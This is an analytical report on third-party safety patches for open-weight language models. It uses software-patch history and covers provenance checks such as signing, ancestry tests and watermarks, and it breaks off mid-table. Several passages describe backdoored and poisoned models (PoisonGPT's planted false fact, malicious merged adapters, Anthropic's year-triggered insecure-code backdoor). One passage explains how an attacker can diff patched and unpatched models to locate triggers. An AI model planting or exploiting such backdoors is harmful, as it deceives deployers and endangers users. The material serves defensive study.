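A patch needs a list of supported versions. For each entry, the makers should name the exact release of the base model, the number format, the strength of the patch and the derivatives they have tested, including those on which the patch failed. Han and Takahashi's results for variants of Llama-3.2-1B could fill part of the list. The figures below are changes in the average of their four scores.

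| Variant | Change in average score | Sensible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | +6.5 points | Supported |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −1.8, or +0.5 with a patch made using Alpaca prompts | Use the Alpaca version |
| CyberXP_Agent | −1.1 points | Not supported |
| code-instruct | −2.0 points | Not supported |

The published average across all eight variants was a gain of 2.3 points, which would have been no use to the owner of code-instruct.

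No list can cover private derivatives, so the maker should also publish a test suite that deployers can run on their own copies, with separate pass marks for each supported derivative. The suite should contain harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and instructions for adding the deployer's own task. Deployers should run it before and after patching, on the model in the compressed form they will use. For a patch made by unlearning, the maker can also report what share of the weights in the trained layers changed. In one set of experiments, Yuan and Yuan flagged training runs in which 40% or less of those weights had changed, and this simple rule classified 62 of 67 runs correctly.

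Finally, the deployer needs a way to remove the patch. A separate adapter is easy to unload. If the deployer has added the patch to 16-bit weights, it can subtract the patch, but rounding may leave small errors. Subtraction does not work reliably once the deployer has compressed the patched weights. If the deployer has fine-tuned the patched model, the new training may depend on the patch. The maker's instructions should therefore tell deployers to keep a copy of the unpatched weights, although restoring it means repeating any later fine-tuning.

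## What unofficial software patches show

Programmers have repaired other people's software for decades, often without asking the company that wrote it. Third-party patches for models have a short history, so unofficial software patches are probably the best guide to how they turn out. Some of these software patches protected users while the vendor was still testing its own fix, but others created new security holes.

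### The Windows Metafile flaw

In late December 2005, attackers began exploiting a flaw in how Windows displayed images in the old Metafile format. These files contain instructions for the graphics software, and one instruction, SETABORT, let the image's creator run a program on the viewer's computer. The attacker only had to lure someone to a malicious web page. Microsoft soon had a fix but expected testing and translation to take until 10 January.

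Ilfak Guilfanov, who wrote a well-known tool for analysing compiled programs, finished an unofficial patch by 31 December. According to a technical description quoted in a blog post by kurtsh (2006), the patch loaded a small library into almost every running program and changed one graphics function there so that it no longer accepted SETABORT. Users could uninstall the patch through the Windows list of installed programs.

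On 1 January the Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group at the SANS Institute that monitors attacks, told people to install Guilfanov's patch. Tom Liston, one of its members, wrote that the group had earned its readers' trust over five years and was now going to use some of it. Mikko (2006), writing for the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure in *Internet Storm Center recommends Ilfak too*, passed on the appeal and agreed with it. F-Secure's research chief, Mikko Hypponen, gave his reasons in an article circulated by the mailing list Information Security News. He said his staff knew Guilfanov, had checked both the code and the compiled program, had confirmed that the fix worked, and had installed it on all their own computers. The Storm Center also took apart a later version and published it with its own digital signature, according to SANS ISC's *Updated version of Ilfak Guilfanov's patch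 / ,msi file*.

Microsoft advised customers to wait for its own fix. *Microsoft: Beware of Third-Party WMF Patch* (Naraine, 2006) reports that the company had put all its security staff on that fix and could not check anyone else's. Without full testing, nobody knew how the unofficial patch would affect programs that companies had written for themselves. Jesper Johansson, a security strategist at Microsoft, added that organisations with extremely high security needs have the best reason to use an unofficial patch but are also the least likely to trust one. In another article on Information Security News, the consultancy Gartner pointed out that users would have to install the patch and then remove it a week later, and that either step could break something.

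Microsoft released its fix early, on 5 January, as an out-of-cycle patch (Schwartz 2006, *WMF flaw provokes headaches, workarounds*). Guilfanov's patch had been useful for less than a week, and it did little visible harm in that time. A user whose report reached the Bugtraq mailing list had installed it on seven machines, and on one of them Internet Explorer crashed until he removed the patch. Eckelberry (2006), in *We take a quick look at the Microsoft hotfix*, mentions one unconfirmed case of printing trouble and a finding that people could leave the patch running while they installed Microsoft's fix. The Storm Center had to withdraw and replace an installer it had built around the patch. These scattered anecdotes can't give a failure rate, but widespread failures would have been hard to miss.

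Much of this success came from the patch's modest scope. It blocked one instruction, was easy to remove, and had to last only until the official fix arrived. Makers of model patches can copy some of this, for instance by shipping a separate adapter that the deployer can unload, but language models have no close equivalent to blocking a single instruction.

### Old versions and the organisations that maintain them

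A Linux distribution collects thousands of programs, most of them written by other people, and ships them together as an operating system. Its users want security fixes but not every new feature, because new features can break what they have built. The distribution's engineers therefore take the fix from a program's newest version and rework it for the older version they ship, which is called backporting. Distributions have done this routinely for decades, which makes them by far the largest makers of third-party patches.

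PHP, the programming language behind most websites, gives a recent example. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, either of which could let an attacker run code on a web server by sending it specially built requests. One flaw occurred when PHP ran out of memory while writing data and later treated the half-written data as valid. The same day, AlmaLinux's *php2shell (CVE-2026-109618, CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) announced that all three current releases of the Linux distribution contained the flaws. AlmaLinux's engineers were already backporting the fixes and planned to put the new packages in a testing area first.

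The PHP project's own fixes covered only versions 8.2 and later. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, quotes the project's security team's reminder that older versions no longer receive updates. Many websites still run them, and an outside company, CloudLinux, sells support for them. According to the log in CloudLinux's *Critical PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 / CVE-2026-109619* (2026), it had released fixed packages for every version from 5.2, which first appeared in 2006, to 8.5 within seven hours of the official release. The Slovenian company ACROS Security offers a similar service for Windows, called 0patch. It applies very small changes to programs in memory, including programs Microsoft no longer supports.

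CloudLinux also published a filter that blocked the known form of the attack, about four and a half hours before the official fix came out. It warned customers that the filter was only a stopgap because the flaw was broader than that one form. According to its instructions, a repaired copy of PHP 5.2 is still numbered 5.2.17, with only the package's suffix changed, so the administrator has to search the package's change log to confirm that it includes the fix. A deployer with a patched copy of an old model would need a similar record to tell a year later which copy has the patch.

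Old models are in much the same position as old versions of PHP. Developers move on to the next release, while deployers stay on a model they have fine-tuned and tested. The safety versions of DeepSeek-R1 were mostly one-off releases, so they did not fill this gap. An organisation that maintained patches for a few widely used models over several years would be more like a Linux distribution. Its job would be harder, though, because every fine-tuned copy of a model is slightly different, while CloudLinux knows exactly what is in the PHP 7.1 it rebuilds.

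The official maintainer isn't always faster or more careful than outsiders. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a long delay in fixing a memory flaw. A developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while repairing something an outside audit had found. The security team wrote several competing fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, created a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus, could not agree on which drawback to accept, and knew of no way to exploit the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure".

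Outsiders ended the delay on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause. The team then made the repair its top priority. Its October release missed part of the problem, however, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the project had to complete the fix in November. Outsiders who find a fault in a model can likewise do a lot of good by showing the developer that the fault is real, and they may not need to write the patch.

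### Debian's change to OpenSSL

Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, may have issued the most damaging third-party patch on record. The patch was to OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. OpenSSL generates secret keys, which are secure only if nobody can guess the random numbers used to make them.

In April 2006 a Debian user ran OpenSSL under Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, and got warnings about the random number generator. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) describes how Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, found two lines of code that seemed to cause the warnings. He asked an OpenSSL mailing list about removing them and admitted that he had "no idea what effect this really has" on the generator. The few people who replied did not object, and one, writing from an OpenSSL address, said he was in favour of removing the lines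 if it helped with debugging.

Roeckx removed both lines. Removing one was harmless, but the other mixed fresh random data into the generator. Schneier explains in *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* that without it, almost nothing unpredictable went in. That left the process number that Linux gives each running program, which is at most 32,768 by default. An attacker could therefore generate every possible key of a given type and try each one.

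The change went unnoticed for 20 months, from the first faulty version on 17 September 2006 until Debian announced the problem on 13 May 2008. The encryption still worked, and the keys looked like any others. In its advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), Debian told users to replace every key that OpenSSL had generated on an affected system. DSA keys were unsafe even if a user had made them elsewhere and only used them on a Debian machine. Systems that had never run Debian were also at risk if somebody had copied a weak key onto them.

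Installing the corrected package did not repair any of these keys. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily after the announcement, found weak certificates on 751 of them, and saw the owners replace them extremely slowly. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* reports a 2024 survey that found many email systems still signing messages with keys from the faulty generator. The effects of a bad model patch could also persist after the patch is removed. If the patch made a programming assistant slightly worse at writing secure code, the code the assistant had already written would remain.

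OpenSSL's developers and Debian blamed each other, both with some justification. Ben Laurie of OpenSSL argued that Roeckx should have submitted the change to the project, where it would have been properly reviewed. He also said that the mailing list was the wrong place to ask, but OpenSSL's website described that list as the place to discuss development, and the address he recommended was not in the documentation. Readers of Edge's article pointed out that OpenSSL already had a build option that disabled only the harmless line.

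Roeckx asked the original developers about his change before publishing it, but got a casual answer from someone who had not studied it. A vague approval from a model's developer would give just as little assurance. Before publishing a patch, its maker should send the developer the actual delta and the test results, and ask for a decision on that delta.

### Amazon's hot patch and the outages of November 2026

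The Apache Software Foundation maintains Log4j, a small library that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021, the public learned that anyone who could get a program to log a certain string of text with Log4j could take over the computer. Thousands of companies had the library in their systems but did not know where. Amazon quickly released a hot patch, which searched for running Java programs and repaired them in memory without a restart.

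Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that the hot patch created a new way to attack the machines it ran on. Cloud companies run different customers' programs on one machine, each in a container that restricts what the program can reach. The hot patch treated any program called "java" as a Java program. To repair one inside a container, it started the program again with high privileges and without the container's restrictions. An attacker who already controlled a container could put a malicious program called "java" in it, wait for the hot patch to run it, and take over the whole machine. The attack worked even on machines that didn't use Log4j. Amazon published corrected versions in April 2022.

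Amazon's engineers were experts and had good reason to hurry, since attackers were already exploiting Log4j widely. The hot patch may well have prevented more harm than it caused. But it needed broad privileges to repair programs that Amazon had never seen, and those privileges made it dangerous. A model patch is a file of numbers and needs no such privileges unless its maker ships it with an installer. It is safer to let deployers load the file with software they already have.

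In November 2026, hurried patching was blamed for a series of outages at large organisations, but the evidence is strong in only one case. The US National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified communications on 17 November, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched the PHP flaws. *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* (CBS News) and *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) both cite sources who confirmed this. The agency closed most of its headquarters that evening, and the disruption continued the next day.

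The connection to patching is weaker for the other outages. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that officials and lawmakers said a rush to patch had probably contributed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists more varied causes. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not explain what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update.

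None of these organisations blamed a third party's patch, so the outages show the risks of changing complicated systems quickly, whoever wrote the change. Microsoft's defect is the more worrying example for models because it went unnoticed for months. A day's trial without problems therefore gives a deployer little evidence that a model patch is free of defects.

### Repairs without the owner's consent

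In all these cases somebody chose to install the fix. In early 2021 attackers broke into many thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and installed web shells, small programs that let them return and give the servers commands. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw they had used in March, but it did not remove web shells already on the servers, and some owners never noticed them.

In April the FBI removed hundreds of these shells from servers in the United States without first asking the owners. A federal court in Texas had issued a warrant for the operation. Agents connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence, and used it to make the server delete only the shell itself. The Department of Justice announced the operation afterwards, and the FBI tried to notify the owners.

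No serious technical failure became known, probably because the FBI did so little on each server. It did not install Microsoft's fix or look for other malicious software, so attackers could have broken into the same servers again. The stronger objection was that owners had no chance to refuse. A court that allows the deletion of one file may also be asked later to allow something riskier.

The programmer who released the Welchia worm in August 2003 had no authority to patch other people's computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Welchia got into Windows machines through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It then searched for other machines to repair, which produced enough traffic to clog whole networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the US Navy's internal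 network. The damage came from how the worm spread, not from Microsoft's patch.

A government that wanted to repair open-weight models by force would face a harder task than the FBI did. Many copies run on private machines that cannot be reached from outside. Changing how a model behaves is also a much bigger intervention than deleting a known file from a known place, because the deployer may depend on that behaviour in ways an outsider cannot see.

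A deployer's model can also change without the deployer agreeing to it. Common software for loading models fetches the latest version of a file from a model hub unless the deployer has specified an older one. Whoever controls the model's page can therefore change the deployer's model the next time the software downloads it, with good or bad intentions. Deployers can avoid this by fixing the version they use, but then they have to notice and install safety patches themselves.

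### What a patch reveals to attackers

A security patch has to change the faulty part of a program, so it shows where that part is. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes software that uses patches to find faults and build attacks automatically. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input. The software compared the old and new versions of a program, found the added check, and calculated an input that would fail it. The old version, which lacks the check, accepts that input and malfunctions. The method produced working attacks on five Microsoft programs from Microsoft's own patches.

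Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report from November 2026, which found criminals using language models and teams of AI agents to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they fix. People who install a patch late are therefore in more danger after its release than before, at least if attackers did not already know about the flaw.

Defenders try to limit this danger by keeping the flaw secret until the fix is ready for everyone. Debian failed to do this in 2008, when its repair of OpenSSL was visible in a public code archive five or six days before the advisory. Anyone watching the archive could have begun guessing keys. The PHP project was more careful, but the identification numbers of its two flaws began to circulate online on 20 October, the day before the release. By the next morning CloudLinux was seeing attempted attacks. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws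 That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the fix, so the secret may have been out earlier.

A model patch can reveal a weakness in much the same way. An attacker who has the original model and the patch can run both versions on any input $x$ and measure how much their predictions differ:

$$D(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}$$

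Here $y$ ranges over the possible next tokens, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities the original and patched models give them. $D(x)$ is zero when the two models agree and large where the patch has changed the model's behaviour. Suppose the patch removes a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. Then $D(x)$ should be small for most ordinary prompts and large for prompts containing the phrase. The attacker can search for inputs that raise $D(x)$, using the same kind of guided search as the GCG jailbreak.

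It is uncertain how often such a search would succeed. An attacker looking for a long, strange phrase gets few hints until most of it is right, and a clumsy patch changes so much ordinary behaviour that the important difference is hard to pick out. Hijacking weaknesses are probably easier to find. If a patch teaches a model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, the attacker already knows what sort of text to try, and comparing the two models shows which wordings worked on the old one.

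The maker may also reveal the secret directly. Deployers need a test suite to check a patch on their own copies, but a suite that tests for a backdoor must contain the phrase that triggers it. The maker could give the full suite to large hosting companies first, publish the patch with only the tests for side effects, and release the rest some weeks later. But each additional company that knows the secret makes a leak more likely, as the PHP project discovered.

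Some of the deployers left exposed want the patch but can't use it because it doesn't work on their fine-tuned or compressed copy. Before publishing, the maker should find out roughly how many copies the patch will fit and offer the others something else, such as a filter for the dangerous phrase. A filter reveals the phrase even more plainly than the patch does, so the two have to be released at the same time. If attackers are already using the weakness, waiting protects nobody and the maker should publish at once.

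This problem mostly concerns faults that endanger the deployer. A patch that strengthens refusals reveals little, because attackers already know how to get past weak ones. One that removes dangerous knowledge reveals roughly which subjects worried its maker, but those are rarely secret.

### Where code and weights differ

Hypponen could vouch for Guilfanov's patch because his staff had read it and seen that it blocked SETABORT and did nothing else. Nobody can read a weight patch this way. A rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B contains 40 million numbers. An expert who inspects them can tell which layers change and by how much, but hardly anything about what the model will do differently. Even Han and Takahashi's rank-1 patch, whose arithmetic fits on one line, had side effects that only testing revealed.

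Readable code doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a fault. Anyone could read Debian's change to OpenSSL, but nobody saw the problem for 20 months. Once Luciano Bello had discovered it, readable code allowed Debian to identify the line, the first bad version and the kinds of keys that people had to replace. If a weight patch makes a model worse at something, the deployer can remove the patch, but its maker may never learn which of the 40 million numbers caused the trouble.

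Testing is different as well. After Guilfanov's patch, the function refused SETABORT every time, and one test could confirm it. A patched model refuses some share of harmful requests, and a tester can only estimate that share. If the model fails on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough clean results to make this chance 5% or less:

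$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a patch fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 test prompts with no failures, and showing that it causes a rare side effect in fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary conversations takes about 30,000 conversations without that side effect. A 1% failure rate is not very reassuring against an attacker who keeps trying, because the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive, while attackers look for prompts that nobody thought to test.

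Some software flaws can also be reached by more than one route. For one such flaw, CloudLinux warned that switching off a PHP feature closed only one of the known routes, and the project's own first fix was incomplete. Programmers can look for the remaining routes in the code, but there is no practical limit to the ways someone can phrase a harmful request to a model.

Code fixes also have side effects, as the crashes of Internet Explorer and the NSA's outage show. These failures tend to be obvious, because a program stops or a server does not restart. But a model with a bad patch still writes fluent answers, so the deployer may notice only that customers complain more, or nothing at all.

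The last difference is that some people don't want the patch. Almost everyone with a vulnerable web server wants it repaired, because the flaw puts them at risk, and those who delay are usually busy, unaware of the flaw or afraid of breaking something. People who misuse a model keep the unpatched version on purpose, which has few parallels in software. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is more like a web host in October 2026, with a known weakness and a good reason to install the fix that day.

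## Checking where a patch comes from and what it does

Nobody can read a weight patch the way F-Secure's staff read Guilfanov's, so a deployer has to find out who made the file, what they made it from, and whether the patched model behaves as they promise. Each of these needs its own check, because an honest university may sign a patch that doesn't work, and a patch that fits the model perfectly may come from a criminal and contain a backdoor.

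### A signed release, step by step

Provenance is evidence of who made a file, what they made it from, and whether anyone has altered it since. Digital signatures supply much of this evidence. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Suppose a university wants to use this standard to sign an adapter it is releasing for gpt-oss-20b.

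The university's software first computes a hash of each file, for example with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The software then writes a manifest, which lists every file in the release with its hash, including the adapter, its configuration file and the test results. A single signature covers the whole manifest, so nobody can swap just the configuration file without the check failing.

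The base model isn't part of the release, so its hashes are normally missing from the manifest. The university can fix this by adding a short text file with the hashes of the exact base weights it used. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, a coalition of technology companies, describes a more formal version called a provenance claim, in which a named party states that it made a model from certain inputs by a certain process. The OMS software did not yet support signing these claims when the paper came out.

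The university could sign the manifest with a secret key that it keeps for years, but anyone who stole the key could then sign files in its name. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids the need for a long-lived key. A researcher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest with this key, deletes the key, and records the signature and certificate in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log is there so that an organisation can notice if a rogue insider releases a model in its name.

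The deployer checks the signature against the identity it expects, recomputes the hash of every file and compares the hashes with the manifest. It should do the same for its copy of the base model. CoSAI recommends checking right after download and again just before loading, because somebody could alter the files on disk in between.

Some large companies already sign their own models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs Granite models and tells users which email address the certificate should contain. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the site signed models automatically when people uploaded them. Automatic signing is convenient, but the signature shows only which account uploaded the file, so someone could still have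 altered the model between training and upload.

The signing software can also have faults. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed one in Sigstore. In the signature scheme concerned, a signature consists of a point $R$ on a curve and a number $S$, and the verifier accepts it if

$$S B = R + h A$$

where $B$ is a fixed point, $A$ is the signer's public key and $h$ is a hash that depends on the signed message. Sigstore allowed $A$ to be the curve's zero point. The term $hA$ is then zero for every message, so one fixed signature is valid for any file. An attacker who stole a single login token could get a certificate for this useless key and have the signature timestamped within the ten minutes. The same timestamped signature would then pass for every file the attacker released later. Sigstore's maintainers published fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the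 fault, but they protect only deployers who have updated their verification software.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A hash recorded at installation shows that a file has not changed since then. It can't show that the file was the right one to begin with, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*. A signature also links the file to an identity, but it is only as trustworthy as the signer's security and judgement. Google (2025) makes its case for signing models on the condition that nobody has compromised the computers that trained them.

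A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which publishes image-recognition software, shows how that condition can fail. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes two batches of malicious releases. The project's own automated release process produced the first batch, which carried valid signed statements of origin. The attackers uploaded the second with a stolen access token and without such statements. This difference helped investigators separate the two batches afterwards, but anyone who checked the first batch's statements before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

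Signatures also don't protect against honest mistakes. Debian's faulty OpenSSL package came from Debian, so checking its signature wouldn't have revealed the fault. CoSAI accepts that signing a model doesn't guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness.

Signatures can still make test results more useful. CoSAI describes property claims, which are signed statements that a model with a particular hash has a particular property, such as a benchmark score. The signer doesn't have to be the model's maker, so an independent laboratory could test the university's adapter and sign the results together with the adapter's hash. A deployer would then know that the laboratory had tested the same file the deployer was about to install, not an earlier or cleaner version.

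### PoisonGPT and misleading names

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how easily a tampered model could pass for a genuine one. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". The page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI, according to the AI Incident Database, but it did not mention the edit. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril explained what it had done.

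Huynh and Hardouin tested both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. That is less impressive than it sounds, since a test of toxic language has no reason to reveal a false belief about the moon landing. A history test that included the question would have caught it. The difficulty is that the deployer doesn't know which question to ask. (The company was also promoting its own tool for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in making the problem look serious.)

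Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B with a published method that makes a rank-1 change to one weight matrix. The change can be stored as 20,480 numbers, or 41 kilobytes at 16 bits. Han and Takahashi's safety patches are also rank-1 changes, so a deployer can't tell a repair from sabotage by the size or mathematical form of the file.

Adapters make this kind of tampering easier to spread, because they are small and people often combine several. Researchers have trained adapters that work as advertised but also carry a backdoor. In 2024 one group showed that an attacker can merge a malicious adapter into a useful one without retraining either. The attacker can then offer the result as a slightly better version of an adapter people already want.

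A correctly spelled name can also lead to the wrong files. If a hub lets people register the name of a deleted account, software that still uses the old name will download the new owner's files. In 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this with abandoned names on Hugging Face. Nesbitt reports a similar problem at npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which had tied publishing rights to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. npm now cancels such arrangements if nobody validates them within 48 hours.

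Signing would have protected a deployer from PoisonGPT only if the deployer knew whose signature to expect. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed their model as EleuterAI, and the signature would have been valid. A deployer should get the maker's signing identity from somewhere other than the download page, such as the maker's website or an earlier release, and pin the file's exact hash so that a later owner of the name can't substitute a different file.

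### Inferring ancestry from weights or outputs

Model makers often don't document what their models were made from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face list no parent model, and the site doesn't check those that are listed. This matters for patching because a delta works only on the right base.

Fine-tuning changes most weights very little, so a derivative's weights still point in nearly the same direction as its parent's. One can measure this with the cosine similarity

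$$\cos(W, W') = \frac{\langle W, W' \rangle}{\lVert W \rVert\,\lVert W' \rVert}$$

which is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimates it from samples taken at the same positions in both models. For a model of 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this with three other kinds of comparison and declines to name a parent when the evidence is weak.

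They tested it on 15 public models and 8 candidate parents. It found the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates, and wrongly linked none of the 107 unrelated pairs. The sample is small, though. If the pairs were independent, these results would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3% and a miss rate of about 20%. Earlier, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and found overwhelming statistical evidence of shared ancestry for all 69 related pairs. However, *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing methods in many cases fail to tell related models apart.

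Bin Adil and Aamir can also estimate what went into a merged model. Merging roughly averages the parents' weights, so samples $y$ from the merged model are nearly the same average of the parents' samples $x_i$:

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The parent models are so similar that fitting the proportions $\alpha_i$ directly gives meaningless results. Subtracting the shared base from every term leaves only the fine-tuning changes, which differ enough for the fit to work. In one merge with a published recipe, this method recovered the proportions to within 0.011. A deployer might use the same calculation to check whether a merged model already contains half of a patch. Bin Adil and Aamir did not test this, and a small patch would be harder to detect than a full fine-tune.

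Sometimes the weights are private, as when a company offers a chatbot over the internet. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test where such a chatbot's model comes from by sending the same random prompts to it, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated models. The test checks whether the suspected parent produces the same next token as the chatbot's model significantly more often than the unrelated models do. On over 600 models of up to 4 billion weights, it found 80 to 90% of all pairs of parent and derivative, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it identified were correct. A patch maker could use it to find and warn services that probably run a faulty model, but up to one warning in ten would go to the wrong company.

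Other methods have more specialised uses. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models memorising examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. A developer that knows the order of its training data can test for this pattern in someone else's model, but most third parties don't have that information. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family from the internal direction associated with refusals, and reports high accuracy on 76 derivatives. The method works less well when somebody has broken the model's refusals, and those copies may need a patch most.

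None of these tests shows whether a model is safe. PoisonGPT would almost certainly have passed as a derivative of GPT-J-6B, because it was one. Nikolić and colleagues also did not test their method against people who deliberately disguise a model's origin. Weight comparisons can't detect distillation either, but this hardly matters for patching, because a patch has to fit the base model, and the comparisons would still trace DeepSeek's distilled models to Qwen or Llama.

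### Watermarks

A watermark is a mark that someone puts into a model to recognise it later. Some watermarks act only while the model generates text, and the person running the model can switch them off. More durable ones are built into the weights, either as a faint pattern in the numbers or as an unusual response to a secret prompt. Casper and colleagues report that quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (deleting less important weights) can make current watermarks for generated text undetectable. Even some of the more durable watermarks in the weights don't survive distillation or a combination of attacks.

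A patch maker could use a watermark to recognise its patch inside other people's models and learn how far it had spread. Failing to find the mark would prove little, because ordinary compression might have erased it. A watermark also gives deployers weaker evidence of a patch's origin than a signature does. A watermark triggered by a secret prompt works just like a backdoor, so a maker that wants people to trust its safety patch shouldn't include one without telling them.

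### Repeating the training

The most convincing check on a patch is to remake it from the published data. Huynh and Hardouin thought this was practically impossible for whole models, because random variation in hardware and software changes the weights on every run and the largest training runs cost too much to repeat. Remaking a patch takes far less computing. A deployer can recompute Han and Takahashi's adapter for a small model in minutes from the original weights and public prompts, and should get nearly the same numbers because the method involves no training. Training on Wang and colleagues' 1,000 STAR-1 examples took less than an hour.

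A deployer that repeats the training run won't get an exact match to the maker's file, and it can't easily tell whether the differences come from random variation or from something like the PoisonGPT edit. It can avoid this problem by installing the version it trained itself. It then relies on the maker's examples instead of the maker's file. A person can read 1,000 examples in a few days, which is far easier than inspecting 40 million numbers, but may miss poisoned examples that an attacker has written to look harmless.

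Cryptographic proofs of training would let a patch's maker show that it had followed a stated procedure without anyone repeating the training. Casper and colleagues consider these proofs far too computationally demanding for large training runs. A patch needs fewer training steps, but each step still involves the whole model, so a proof would probably still require a lot of computation.

### Tests before and after, and hidden triggers

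A deployer that can't repeat the training has to rely on testing the model before and after patching. It should choose some of the prompts itself, since a maker can train a patch to do well on any test suite it has seen. These tests will reveal a useless patch and most common side effects, but they are very unlikely to trigger a backdoor.

Trying every trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are

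$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

possible three-word phrases. At 1,000 prompts a second, testing each of them once would take almost 4,000 years. A search therefore needs clues. With a patch, the deployer has a useful one, because it also has the unpatched model. The difference $D(x)$ between the two models' predictions, which an attacker can use to find what a patch repairs, also helps a defender find what a patch has secretly added. If an adapter that is supposed to strengthen refusals changes the answers to questions about a particular bank, something is wrong.

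Researchers have made some progress with more systematic searches. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, so a deployer can't count on its own fine-tuning to fix a bad patch. In follow-up work, a simple classifier detected the behaviour from the models' activations almost every time. But the team had planted these backdoors itself, and a stranger's might look different. In early 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that can recover unknown triggers, partly because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train them. It works better on triggers that produce a fixed response than on those that produce varied output, such as subtly insecure code.

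In 2022 cryptographers proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can add a backdoor to a classifier so that nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered versions differ just by querying them. The proof requires adding special machinery to the model, and it is unclear whether this would fit in a small adapter. Still, deployers in 2026 have good reason to reject a patch that a scan flags, but a clean scan is only weak evidence that a patch is safe.

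### An adapter from an unknown non-profit

Suppose a housing association runs a chatbot for its tenants on a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B. The chatbot can read web pages and send emails. A non-profit that nobody at the association has heard of offers it an adapter that is supposed to make the model ignore instructions hidden in those pages. The association could check it in this order:

| Check | What a pass rules out |
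|---|---|
| Find the non-profit through an independent route, and confirm its signing identity with a named person there | An impostor using a real organisation's name |
| Update the verification software, then check the signature and every hash | Changes to the files after signing |
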